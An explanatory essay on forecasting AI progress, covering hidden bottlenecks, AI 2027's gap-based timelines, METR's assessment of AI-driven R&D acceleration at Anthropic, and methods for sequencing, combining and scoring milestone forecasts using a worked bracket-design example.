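A system sometimes passes a test without the broad ability that people expected the test to require. Steve Newman, the engineer who founded Scalyr, gives two examples in *The AI Progress Paradox* (Second Thoughts, 2023). Early computer scientists assumed that a machine would have to think to play chess, but programs later played decent chess by searching through possible moves. Similarly, GPT-4 passed the Advanced Placement biology exam with what Newman considers shallow reasoning and an enormous store of facts.

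People draw the wrong conclusions from accurate scores on such tests. By 2018, language models had outperformed people on a reading comprehension benchmark but were still useless for most tasks, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*.

Newman also argues that people can see the full size of some problems only after solving part of them. A self-driving car has to stay in its lane before it can encounter windblown trash, and it has to handle trash before it can drive enough miles to encounter fire crews. When cars reached that stage, people put traffic cones on their hoods to confuse them, and one drove into wet concrete. He concludes that estimates based on current abilities will usually be too optimistic.

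Newman's own essay is an example of the opposite mistake. He thought language models were succeeding only at tasks a person could do in a few minutes without revising, and he did not expect larger versions of the same models to get much further. Agents now spend weeks revising software against a test suite. He did warn that AI might master particular tasks unexpectedly fast because they don't need general intelligence, and work with a reliable checker that is easy to run seems to be one such case.

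For a bracket, the next limit may be a requirement that the brief leaves out. A design that passes every simulated load might still crack after a million small vibrations, or have a pocket that no cutting tool can reach. Engineers may notice such problems only after agents start to pass the simulation regularly. Firms can keep adding requirements as they discover new kinds of failure, so a forecast that they will stop checking the agent's work could prove wrong. This doesn't affect a forecast with a fixed resolution rule, because the 300 briefs and their checks stay the same.

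### The gaps between a benchmark and a job

AI 2027's timelines forecast estimates how long each remaining problem will take to solve. It starts from RE-Bench, a set of automatically scored AI research engineering tasks, such as making a training program run faster. The forecasters, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, first estimate when AI will "saturate" the benchmark by matching about the best human performance on it. They then list what would still separate that system from a superhuman coder, and estimate how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress. Professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch made their own estimates.

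| Gap | What the system must newly be able to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Finish month-long projects 80% of the time, in code of up to 20,000 lines, with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | Do the same in code of up to 500,000 lines or more | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback | Work without tests, from a vague description | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
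| Parallel projects | Handle several codebases that depend on each other | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialization | Do the exact projects that leading AI companies work on | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | Run 30 times as many agents as there are engineers, each 30 times faster | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | Overcome problems that nobody has listed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The figures are median estimates in months. Each milestone includes all the requirements of the one before, so a system must reach them in order, and the forecasters can add up the times. Their simulation then shortens the total to account for AI speeding up its own development, and adds delays such as the time needed to adopt new systems. In April 2025, this method gave a median date of 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. A revision the next month moved Lifland's to 2030.

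For a forecast about well-specified tasks, only the first two gaps matter, because both milestones still come with clear instructions and tests. The medians for those two gaps add up to 21 months for Lifland, 19 for Jurkovic and about 24 for FutureSearch. The medians for the remaining five add up to 21.5, 13.6 and 51 months, respectively. The forecasters nearly agree on the first two gaps, so most of their disagreement is about the later ones. These sums are only a rough guide, because the estimates have long tails. Lifland's 80% range for the first gap alone runs from 2 months to 12 years.

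Lifland and Jurkovic also disagree with FutureSearch about which gap is largest. They think it is the time horizon, while FutureSearch thinks it is working without tests or a precise description. If FutureSearch is right, agents could become very good at writing software that can be checked years before they can replace engineers.

Most of these estimates are based on little data. The forecasters had trend data for the time horizon, cost and speed. They estimated the feedback gap from how much worse agents did on RE-Bench when they couldn't make several attempts and keep the best, which is a fairly indirect measure of how well agents work from a vague description. They say they estimated the other gaps much less rigorously.

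The last row is the forecasters' allowance for problems that nobody can see yet, the kind Newman describes. It makes up 9 to 20% of each total. Including it is better than assuming the list is complete, but there is no good way to tell whether 5.5 months is enough.

Newman thinks the list misses some abilities because they matter only in large projects. In his Second Thoughts essay on projects, he compares Writely, the program that became Google Docs, with Scalyr. Three people built the first version of Writely in about four months, and they could keep the whole system in their heads and fix problems as they came up. Scalyr took about 100 person-years, and its engineers had to look through a month of failures, spot a pattern, and find one change that would prevent a whole category of them. He writes that his Writely skills would have been "utterly inadequate" for that, and that people learn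 little of it from small projects.

The practical difference is the length of project a system has to master. AI 2027's forecasters guess that a superhuman coder will be able to handle projects of about six months by the time it has crossed the gaps. Newman's threshold is 100 person-years, 200 times as long, which takes about 7.6 more doublings. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, that adds 2.7 years. His evidence comes from human careers, though, and agents may not need to learn in the same order. AI 2027's forecasters gave a 40 to 45% chance that each doubling would be easier than the last, on the theory that long projects mostly reuse the same planning and error-correcting skills.

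### The dispute over Amdahl's law

AI 2027 also predicts how much AI will speed up AI research at each stage: about 5 times with a superhuman coder, 25 times with a superhuman AI researcher, and hundreds or thousands of times after that. Critics have challenged these figures using Amdahl's law. Developing a model involves many activities, and AI will probably be much better at some than others. If activities that make up 1% of the work get no faster, the whole process can't become more than 100 times faster.

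One of the forecast's authors replied that the analysis already accounts for such bottlenecks, though he called the team very uncertain. He agreed with the defense that the forecast defines its superhuman AI researcher stage as AI that is better than the best people at every part of AI research, so no slow human activity is left over. The main critic accepted that he had misunderstood the definitions and that his argument largely depended on that misunderstanding.

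But if a system reaches a stage only when its weakest relevant ability is good enough, that ability determines the date. The bottleneck no longer limits the speed-up, but it can delay the stage by years. The author also accepted that the forecast might reflect the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long a project will take when they plan it step by step.

The definition doesn't rule out a bottleneck in the first stage, because a superhuman coder only has to implement experiments, and choosing them can remain a human job. Under Amdahl's law, a coder that is 30 times faster can make research 5 times faster only if at least 83% of the original work was coding. The forecasters expect the first such system to be about as good as the median researcher at judging what to try, which partly addresses this problem. Researchers could also change how they work, for example by running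 many small experiments that used to take too long to program.

Even an AI that is better than people at everything has to wait for its experiments to run. The defenders of AI 2027 consider this a much better objection than the one about human work. They respond that good researchers get far more out of the same computers, and one of them guesses that the best employees at an AI company are about ten times as good at this as the median. The largest predicted speed-ups depend on AI extending that advantage by another factor of ten or a hundred, and nobody knows whether it could.

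### What METR found at Anthropic

A leading AI company is a good place to look for early signs that bottlenecks will soon slow AI development. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed its staff. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concludes that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research rather than running into obvious limits.

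METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the reason. Infobae reports that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but considers that figure very uncertain.

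METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that solving one problem soon exposes a harder one. However, METR says it has little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the work.

Outsiders can't check it, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report and, according to METR, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds its own successors), notes that the removed parts include the analysis of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said in a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is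 Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the company removed the details because they are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up.

Still, Anthropic did not choose the conclusion, and METR has been willing to contradict the company even while hosted by it. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration at the time.

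The published figures are consistent with Amdahl's law. Anthropic employees using the best internal model said in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The pace of Anthropic's progress only doubled. AI would double the overall speed if it made about 55% of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, so the 55% is only an illustration, but it shows that large gains for individuals can coincide with a modest gain for the company.

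People also still make the most important contributions to training a model, which AI can't yet make by itself, according to McCandlish's summary of METR's findings. As AI takes over more of the other work, these contributions will take up a growing share of the remaining time and may become the next bottleneck. METR could therefore find no sign of a limit at a company that is about to reach one. Similarly, while most bracket designs fail on geometry, a table of the failures shows little about tolerances.

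### Bottlenecks that delay progress without stopping it

Progress can keep accelerating despite a series of bottlenecks. In an article on training data, the research group Forethought argues this about the period when AI systems do most AI research. Today's models learned from millions of human-written posts and programs. When an AI system invents a new technique, no such material will exist about it, so the next system will understand the technique less well. Developers can fix this, for instance by having AI write the missing examples, but that takes time and computing power.

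The delay applies to every new technique, so it lengthens every stage by about the same proportion. If three stages would have taken 12, 8 and 5.3 months, and each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 12 and 8 months. Each stage is still shorter than the last, but the third ends about 13 months later, which matters a great deal to anyone forecasting a date. Forethought also says the acceleration could stop altogether, because some improvements in algorithms may work only in larger models trained with more computing power.

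The article is more cautious about tasks outside AI research. Systems trained mainly to do AI research would at first lack data about most other jobs, including examples of how experts do them. Mechanical design could easily be one of them. A finished CAD file shows the shape of a bracket but usually not the drafts the engineer rejected or the reason for moving a hole. An agent might become much better at writing software while its success rate at bracket geometry stayed near 60%, until somebody collected or generated the right examples. Forethought expects future learning methods to need far fewer examples than today's, which would make this bottleneck short-lived. But those methods don't exist yet, so a forecast for the next few years shouldn't rely on them.

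## Forecasting a sequence of milestones instead of one date

A forecaster who knows why most bracket designs fail can turn each bottleneck into a milestone with its own test, and estimate how long agents will take to reach each milestone after the previous one. Combining these estimates gives a probability for each possible finishing date. The forecaster can update these probabilities as soon as an agent reaches the first milestone or takes longer than expected to reach it.

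### Choosing milestones and estimating the waits

For the 300-brief bracket test, a firm might choose these milestones:

| Milestone | Test |
|---|---|
| 1. Simple brackets | On 100 new briefs with one load each, at least 90 designs pass on the first submission |
| 2. Full briefs | The same, with four loads and limits on buckling, movement and mass |
| 3. Dependable success | All 300 designs pass the complete test |

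Each milestone includes everything the one before it required, as in AI 2027's list of gaps.

The tests measure finished brackets, so an agent that finds an unusual way to design them still gets credit. Steve Newman, in *Towards Better Milestones for Monitoring AI Capabilities*, warns that a loosely worded milestone can be met by a fluke. In 1984 a publisher released a book by a computer program called Racter, mainly because a computer had written it. An AI could also get a change accepted by an open-source project just by correcting a spelling mistake. Passing 90 of 100 randomly drawn briefs by accident is much harder.

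The milestones should also require different abilities. Newman imagines a robot that masters skiing, tennis, gymnastics and swimming in quick succession. It has never played on a team or wrestled an opponent, so these successes make it seem closer to mastering every Olympic sport than it is. A list of ten kinds of single-load bracket would be misleading in the same way.

The rules should limit how often anyone can run the test. A 99% reliable agent has roughly a 5% chance of passing all 300 briefs. If the firm tested it every month with new briefs, it would have about a 45% chance of passing at least once in a year.

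To estimate each wait, a forecaster asks how long agents would take to reach the next milestone if one reached the previous milestone today. The estimate should exclude problems that developers will already have solved by then. Eli Lifland did this for AI 2027's feedback gap, the step from working with tests to working from a vague description. He guessed that agents would need 1 to 18 months to learn to work without feedback on a benchmark, and multiplied that by 2 to 10 because real projects give even less feedback. He then kept only 10 to 50% because he expected work on earlier milestones to cover the rest. He used OpenAI's o3-mini model to combine these ranges into an estimate of 0.8 to 45 months.

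Nikola Jurkovic's reasoning about the same gap gives 6 to 12 months, but his published median is 3 months. That is because the forecast uses the geometric midpoint of each range as the median, and he chose a wide range of 0.5 to 18 months. Estimates like these are rough judgments, even when they are reported with decimal places.

### Adding the waits

Suppose each of the three waits lasts 6 months with probability 0.3, 12 months with probability 0.4, and 24 months with probability 0.3. The numbers are invented, and for now the waits are independent, so reaching the first milestone quickly doesn't change the probabilities for the second wait.

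To find the chance of a given total, the forecaster adds the chances of all the sequences of waits that produce it. For example, waits of 6, 12 and 24 months add up to 42 months and can occur in six orders. Each order has a probability of 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.036, so the chance of a 42-month total is 6 × 0.036 = 0.216.

| Total | Chance | Chance of finishing by then |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 2.7% | 2.7% |
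| 24 months | 10.8% | 13.5% |
| 30 months | 14.4% | 27.9% |
| 36 months | 14.5% | 42.4% |
| 42 months | 21.6% | 64.0% |
| 48 months | 14.4% | 78.4% |
| 54 months | 8.1% | 86.5% |
| 60 months | 10.8% | 97.3% |
| 72 months | 2.7% | 100% |

The median total is 42 months, with a range of 18 to 72. Adding the three 12-month medians gives only 36 months, and the agent has a 42% chance of finishing by then. The median total is higher than that sum because a slow wait is 12 months longer than the median, while a fast one is only 6 months shorter.

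The 2023 Gradient essay *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* argues that hurdles are "stronger together than they are apart." In this example, each of the three waits has a 70% chance of lasting a year or less, but the chance that all three do is only 34%.

The median total falls to 36 months if the first milestone takes 6 months and rises to 54 if it takes 24. The forecaster can raise the median to 54 a year before the agent reaches the milestone, because once 12 months have passed without success, 24 is the only possibility left.

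Adding the waits is correct only if each one begins when the previous one ends. If developers worked on three separate problems at once, starting today, the slowest would determine the finishing date, and the median would be 24 months instead of 42. A forecaster who estimates the time from today to solve each problem and then adds the estimates will predict a date that is much too late.

### Causes that affect several waits

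The waits between milestones are unlikely to be independent. Redwood Research points out in its essay on easily checked software that more useful AI also speeds up AI development, so being further along than expected is a reason to expect faster progress afterwards. AI 2027's simulation makes the waits positively correlated, on the theory that if one ability is hard to develop, the others probably are too.

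The table compares independent waits with two alternatives. In the first, a single cause such as funding makes all three waits equally long. In the second, there is a 50% chance that such a cause exists, and otherwise the waits are independent.

| | Independent | Even chance of a shared cause | Shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median total | 42 months | 36 months | 36 months |
| Chance of 24 months or less | 13.5% | 21.8% | 30% |
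| Chance of 60 months or more | 13.5% | 21.8% | 30% |
| Median if the first wait is 6 months | 36 months | 18 months | 18 months |
| Median if the first wait is 24 months | 54 months | 72 months | 72 months |

A shared cause doesn't change the shortest or longest possible total wait, but it makes both much more likely. It also makes the timing of the first milestone far more informative about later ones. But if a company solves one problem by taking engineers away from the next, a short first wait makes a long second one more likely, and total waits cluster around the middle of the range.

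Money is probably the most important shared cause. AI 2027's forecast assumes that growth in computing power halves from 2029, so a milestone that slips past that year also delays the ones after it. A critic in *Comments on AI 2027* expects a much sharper effect, arguing that if superhuman coding takes until 2028 instead of 2027, AI companies could run out of investors first, delaying more general AI until the mid-2030s or later. He notes that OpenAI's planned 2028 research budget of $183 billion exceeds all the venture capital that went into business software worldwide in 2024. Lifland replied that a near miss in 2027 would still bring in revenue and investment, so he doubts the drop would be so steep.

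Revenue so far supports Lifland's view. In a 2026 discussion on Second Thoughts, AI 2027's forecasters say that the leading companies' revenue has exceeded their scenario's prediction. But the critic's argument was about profit, which high revenue doesn't guarantee.

### Advantages of a sequence

*If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines*, a forum post on which events to forecast, quotes the researcher Michael Aird. He thinks it may be more useful to know when earlier capability levels will arrive, in what order and how far apart, than to know when transformative AI will. Most obviously, a firm designing brackets can find out sooner whether the forecast is going wrong. In the example, the first result arrives within two years, and the last could take six.

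A sequence also helps forecasters narrow a disagreement about a whole scenario to a specific part of it. In the comments on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, after Newman and Greenblatt clarified what the milestones meant, Greenblatt suggested that Newman mostly disagreed about how long people would take to get from one milestone to the next without AI's help. Newman confirmed this.

Milestones are most useful for settling such disputes when the forecasters give them very different probabilities. Suppose a fast forecaster gives milestone 1 an 80% chance within a year, a slow forecaster gives it 40%, and an onlooker initially considers them equally credible. If an agent reaches the milestone within the year, the onlooker should favor the fast forecaster by 2 to 1. If none does, the onlooker should favor the slow one by 3 to 1. If both forecasters had given the milestone 90%, the odds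 between them would stay even whether or not an agent reached it, however impressive the result.

Finding milestones that separate rival views can be hard. Newman originally wrote on Second Thoughts that the views he was comparing, an explosive takeoff and a slower, more complicated path, lead to the same predictions until very advanced AI arrives. Lifland objected that some evidence should appear before then, though he worried that it would be too ambiguous to change many minds. Newman accepted the point and changed his text to say that the predictions do not differ "much." A sequence of milestones therefore has a smaller advantage than the onlooker's odds imply, at least for forecasts of general AI. For brackets, a firm can choose tests on which its forecasters clearly disagree.

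A sequence of milestones is still useful if everything happens faster or slower than expected. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that the scenario's measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the expected pace. If the bracket waits were too optimistic by the same factor, the median would rise from 42 months to about 65, but the milestones and their tests would stay the same.

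Stretching every wait makes sense only if the forecaster has some reason to think the same cause, such as a shortage of computing power, is slowing them all. *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* considers what would happen if two early benchmark targets took six months instead of three, and doubles the rest of the timeline. If the first wait in the bracket example took 24 months instead of 12, that method would give a median total of 84 months, which is longer than the longest possible total in the example. With independent waits, the new median is 54 months.

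### Newman's signs of fast and slow progress

Newman's *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, written around the start of 2025, describes one fast and one slow path to artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defines AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity. Even on the fast path, he could hardly imagine AGI arriving before the end of 2028 without a lot of luck. On the slow path, AI in 2035 is about as much a part of daily life as the smartphone and has disrupted some companies and job markets, but it has not transformed the world.

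He then lists signs that would show which path we are on. These are some of them:

| What to watch | Fast path | Slow path |
|---|---|---|
| Math and programming | Models become more reliable and reach superhuman scores on very hard tests | Results stay hit-and-miss |
| Tasks without a clear right answer | The training methods that worked for math spread to them | Gains stay limited to neatly defined problems |
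| Agents | People widely use them for work that takes several hours | Agents lose track of their plans and are easy to trick |
| New techniques | At least one major breakthrough a year | One every few years |
| Spending on data centers | Keeps growing by a similar percentage each year | Budgets stop growing exponentially |

Newman expected that if AGI were only a few years away, there would be major progress on many of these signs in 2025 and on nearly all of them in 2026.

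The early results were mixed. In *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* (Second Thoughts, August 2025), he described models' performance on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard math problems, as arguably superhuman. But he thought they mostly got there "the wrong way," by using obscure theorems or long brute-force calculations. The second sign pointed toward the slow path. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* (2026), models trained to reason got much better at math and coding but didn't suddenly become able to book a flight. A senior employee at an AI company said this had lengthened his timeline, because he had hoped skill at checkable tasks would spread to everything else. By early 2026, according to the article, many people thought newer agents, such as Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5, were beginning to change this.

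Someone forecasting only the arrival of AGI would have struggled to interpret these results, but a forecaster of bracket design could mostly ignore the second sign, because a simulation checks the brackets. Newman's slow path allows for impressive progress on tasks like that. It differs from the fast path mainly in how reliable agents become and whether they can handle problems that take people more than a few hours. At least for software, agents can already handle longer tasks than the slow path predicted, since METR's 50% horizon has passed 16 hours.

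The list names signs to watch, but it isn't yet a forecast because it doesn't give their order or the waiting times between them. A sign such as whether a model "consistently wows people" also depends on who is judging. Some signs measure adoption, which can lag behind ability.

In the comments, Greenblatt questioned the emphasis on breakthroughs. He asked whether Newman would change his mind if, by January 2027, AI could do most of a research engineer's job and made researchers as productive as if they worked ten times faster. He gave this a 20% chance and thought scaling up existing methods could achieve it. If he was right, someone waiting for one breakthrough a year could miss the fast path. A bracket forecast should therefore test what agents can do, not whether they use a new method.

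### What can go wrong with a sequence

One general improvement could remove several bottlenecks at once. Greenblatt expects AI to automate all parts of AI research at around the same time, apart from vision and physical tasks. Mechanical design involves some spatial judgment, so it may fall partly within his exception, and gains in one area don't always spread, as the flight-booking example shows. If a forecaster assumes a 20% chance that whatever gets agents past the first milestone also gets them past the other two immediately, the median falls from 42 months to 36, and the chance of finishing within two years rises from 13.5% to 31%.

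The next bottleneck may also be one nobody has thought of. The critic in *Comments on AI 2027* says lists of gaps have a poor record for this reason. Lifland answered that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from the final goal, but agreed that the history of chess is a reason for caution.

Newman compares the problem to the film shows at SIGGRAPH, a computer graphics conference he attended in the 1980s and 1990s. One year he would marvel at how real an adventurer looked by torchlight. The next year he would see a program that made hair move naturally and laugh at how cartoonish the old hair had been. Similarly, Newman had never heard Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, mention continuous learning (the ability to pick up skills while working) until the launch of GPT-5, when Altman named it as the missing piece for AGI.

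A forecaster can allow for such surprises by adding an unnamed milestone. If there is a 50% chance of a fourth wait with the same three possible lengths, the median rises from 42 months to 48, and the chance of taking more than five years rises from 3% to 16%. Also including the 20% chance of a shortcut brings the median back to 42 months. The 80% range, which leaves out the fastest and slowest tenths of outcomes, is then 12 to 66 months, compared with 24 to 60 in the original forecast. The original median was reasonable, but the range was too narrow. The weakness of this fix is that nobody knows whether the chance of a hidden bottleneck is 50% or 90%.

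Agents may reach milestones in an unexpected order, as the results for mechanisms and edits suggest. Strictly nested tests prevent this, but not every useful milestone fits inside the next. For example, an agent might learn to design assemblies for 3D printing before it can prepare a single bracket for a milling machine. The forecaster should estimate a separate waiting time for each of these abilities, and add waiting times together only where one task has to come first.

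People can also change a test after seeing the result. If an agent passes 90 of 100 briefs, an engineer may object that the briefs were too easy and ask for a harder set. The harder set may well be useful, but it should become a new milestone, and the old one should still count as reached. Publishing the tests in advance makes this rule easier to enforce.

A test can get harder even if its wording stays the same. Newman proposes a milestone in which AI fixes a given share of the unresolved problem reports on public software projects, with the projects' maintainers deciding which fixes to accept. As AI gets better, it will resolve the easy reports and leave the hard ones, so an agent's score could fall even as the agent improves. Using a fixed set of today's reports would prevent that, but the answers could end up in training data. Bracket briefs avoid both problems if a program generates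 new ones by the same rules each time.

### When to give a date

Some decisions need a date. A firm deciding whether to sign a five-year lease on design offices can't use a forecast of "two milestones from now." A date is also better when one measurement closely tracks the goal or when nobody can observe the steps in between. If only a small step remains, forecasting a sequence would add work without much benefit.

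In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), AI 2027's forecasters say their favorite method is based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI increases coding productivity. They estimate how quickly uplift minus 1 doubles and extend the trend to the level they expect when AI can fully automate coding. If AI made coding 1.5 times as productive and the target were 5 times, uplift minus 1 would have to grow from 0.5 to 4. That takes three doublings, or two years at eight months each. The forecasters can extend the trend this way only because they have defined the milestone at its end. They still combine this method with two others.

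The choice of method may not change the date much. Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder was only about a year earlier when he extended the time-horizon trend than when he added up gaps, both in April 2025 and after the May revision. He trusted the gaps more because using them required him to spell out what the trend left out. The main reason to build a sequence is that other people can check and update its parts.

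To get dates from the bracket example, the forecaster picks a start date and finds the chance of finishing by the end of each year. If the first wait begins in January 2027, the chance is 13.5% by the end of 2028, 42% by the end of 2029, 78% by the end of 2030 and 97% by the end of 2031. The median finish date is the end of June 2030.

The best date to plan for can be earlier or later than the median, depending on whether being late or being early costs more. Suppose the firm has to retrain its designers before it can use the agent, and each month of being ready late costs three times as much as each month of being ready early. The cheapest plan on average is to be ready by the date with a 25% chance that the agent has already arrived, because 1 / (1 + 3) is 25%. In the example, that is 30 months, or mid-2029. If being early costs three times as much as being late, the firm should use the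 75% point, the end of 2030.

The forecaster also has to say whether the date is a median or a most likely year. The critic in *Comments on AI 2027* found the name "AI 2027" odd because the medians in the timelines forecast were 2028, 2030 and 2033. Lifland explained that 2027 was roughly each forecaster's most likely year. It had also been the lead author's median when the project began, and after he moved his median later, changing the story would have taken a lot of work. The most likely year can come well before the median if the distribution has a long tail of later dates, and a reader who mistakes it for the median may prepare too early.

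## Scoring past forecasts and revising your own

On January 14, 2026, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. She specified a measure, a deadline and probabilities, so anyone can score the forecast.

Seven weeks later she explained why her forecast was too low. Claude Opus 4.6 had come out only two and a half months after the model she had started from. She didn't take its 12-hour horizon literally, but its results on individual tasks impressed her. METR estimated that 19 software tasks in its suite would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. With ten months to go, she no longer thought agents would fail half the time at 24-hour tasks in December. Her new guess was a horizon of over 100 hours, if METR could find tasks long enough to measure it.

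METR's November update suggests that Cotra was right to revise her forecast. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If that is a 50% horizon, the result so far is about 40 hours. It could still rise, because Astra came out in September and, at the article's doubling time of 3.6 months, a model released at the end of December would have a horizon of about 85 hours. But METR would have to test that model before the year ends for it to count. METR has also changed its tasks twice since January 14, so the final number will come from a different test than the one Cotra had in mind.

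### The Brier score

The Brier score measures how far a forecast probability was from what happened. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

Cotra's January percentiles amount to three such questions. The table scores them for two possible results.

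| Question | Her probability | Score if the horizon is 38 hours | Score if it is 45 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 15 hours? | 80% | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| More than 24 hours? | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| More than 40 hours? | 20% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Average | | 0.11 | 0.31 |

The forecast scores well if the result is 38 hours and poorly if it is 45, but METR's tests are far too noisy to distinguish between the two. The same result also resolves all three questions, so her scores on them are much weaker evidence of her skill than scores on three unrelated questions would be. A forecaster needs dozens of scored questions before the average is a useful measure of skill.

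Forecasters can't improve their expected score by exaggerating or hedging. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance expects to score 0.21 by saying 70%, but a worse 0.25 by saying 50% or 90%.

### AI 2027 after its first year

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, graded its own scenario in February 2026. These are some of the predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*:

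| Measure | Prediction from April 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| OpenAI's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion by October 2025 |
| AI's speed-up of software research | Rising through 2025 | Behind pace, mostly because the group lowered its estimate of the starting level |

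Other forecasters made similar mistakes. In a survey called AI 2025, respondents expected a SWE-bench Verified score of 88% by the end of the year, but the best agent scored 81%. They underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half.

The time-horizon prediction is harder to grade because the group had published a graph with an error. METR's 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace that the forecasting model actually implied for such a scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace on the published graph, so the grade depends on which curve counts as the prediction.

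The group's overall figure, about 65% of the predicted pace, depends on averaging over categories. Averaging over individual predictions instead would have given 75%, and taking their median would have given 84%. In August, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. New data accounts for part of the increase, but the group had also dropped the benchmark predictions from mid-2025, including the SWE-bench prediction that missed.

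The scenario was more accurate about software than about politics. Its section on early 2026, titled "Coding Automation," was close to what happened. Its section on mid-2026 described the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects, and the authors think they would have heard by now if that were true. The authors graded the scenario themselves, but they published a spreadsheet of their judgments.

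### How one group's dates moved

The same group forecasts when an "automated coder" will exist, meaning an AI that the leading AI company would choose to keep over its human software engineers. These are the medians of three of its forecasters.

| Forecast | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland | Brendan Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2025–26 | Late 2029 | Early 2030s | |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Earlier by a similar amount | |
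| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

The winter dates came from a new model. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), it put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model, largely because it projected a smaller speedup of AI research from AI before that point. The press reported a delay, and The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* quoted Kokotajlo as saying things were going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario." About three months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier again.

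In August the group used three methods, which extended the trends in time horizons, revenue and coding uplift. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives Kokotajlo's inputs for a simple version of the uplift method. He put uplift at 2 times, guessed that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and set the target at 20 times. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. The full versions of all three methods produced similar dates, which made him slightly more confident. But he had chosen the inputs for all three, and the group acknowledged that its members might have unconsciously picked numbers that fit their existing views.

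In the August update, the group also specified that its forecasts would from then on assume AI develops as fast as is technically possible. It had never made clear whether it was allowing for governments or companies deliberately slowing development, so the August medians and earlier ones may refer to slightly different events.

Less than three months later, the group revised its forecast by more than it had all year. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on November 10, forecasts a more demanding milestone, a superhuman AI researcher. A company with such a system would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. All the forecasters now think it will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. Kokotajlo had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland's median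 had been about 2030, according to the commentary *Quickly, There's No Time*.

The biggest cause was METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues attribute a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI alone. Kokotajlo, who made the most aggressive of their August forecasts, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. If METR is right, his forecast gets a Brier score above 0.92. The group's assumption about the speed-up from AI had also pushed its dates back the previous winter.

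The group then recalculated using simple extensions of recent trends, which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. It also reran its August model and kept only the simulated futures in which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November, which gave a median of February 2027. The median moved later when the group also required the speed-up to be only 1.2-fold in May, because fewer of the remaining futures had the very fastest growth.

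February 2027 is a weak estimate. For Kokotajlo's version, it depends on the fewer than 4% of simulated futures that matched. Those futures come from a model that the group says went wrong for reasons it hasn't yet worked out. The low end of METR's range for the acceleration is also only 1.3-fold. If AI caused 80% of a 1.3-fold speed-up, its share would be about 1.2-fold, which would not have been surprising in August.

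Other people disagree about how much to revise. *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. Anthropic's redactions make the dispute hard to settle. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Cotra is alarmed by the results, but she too calls for "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence."

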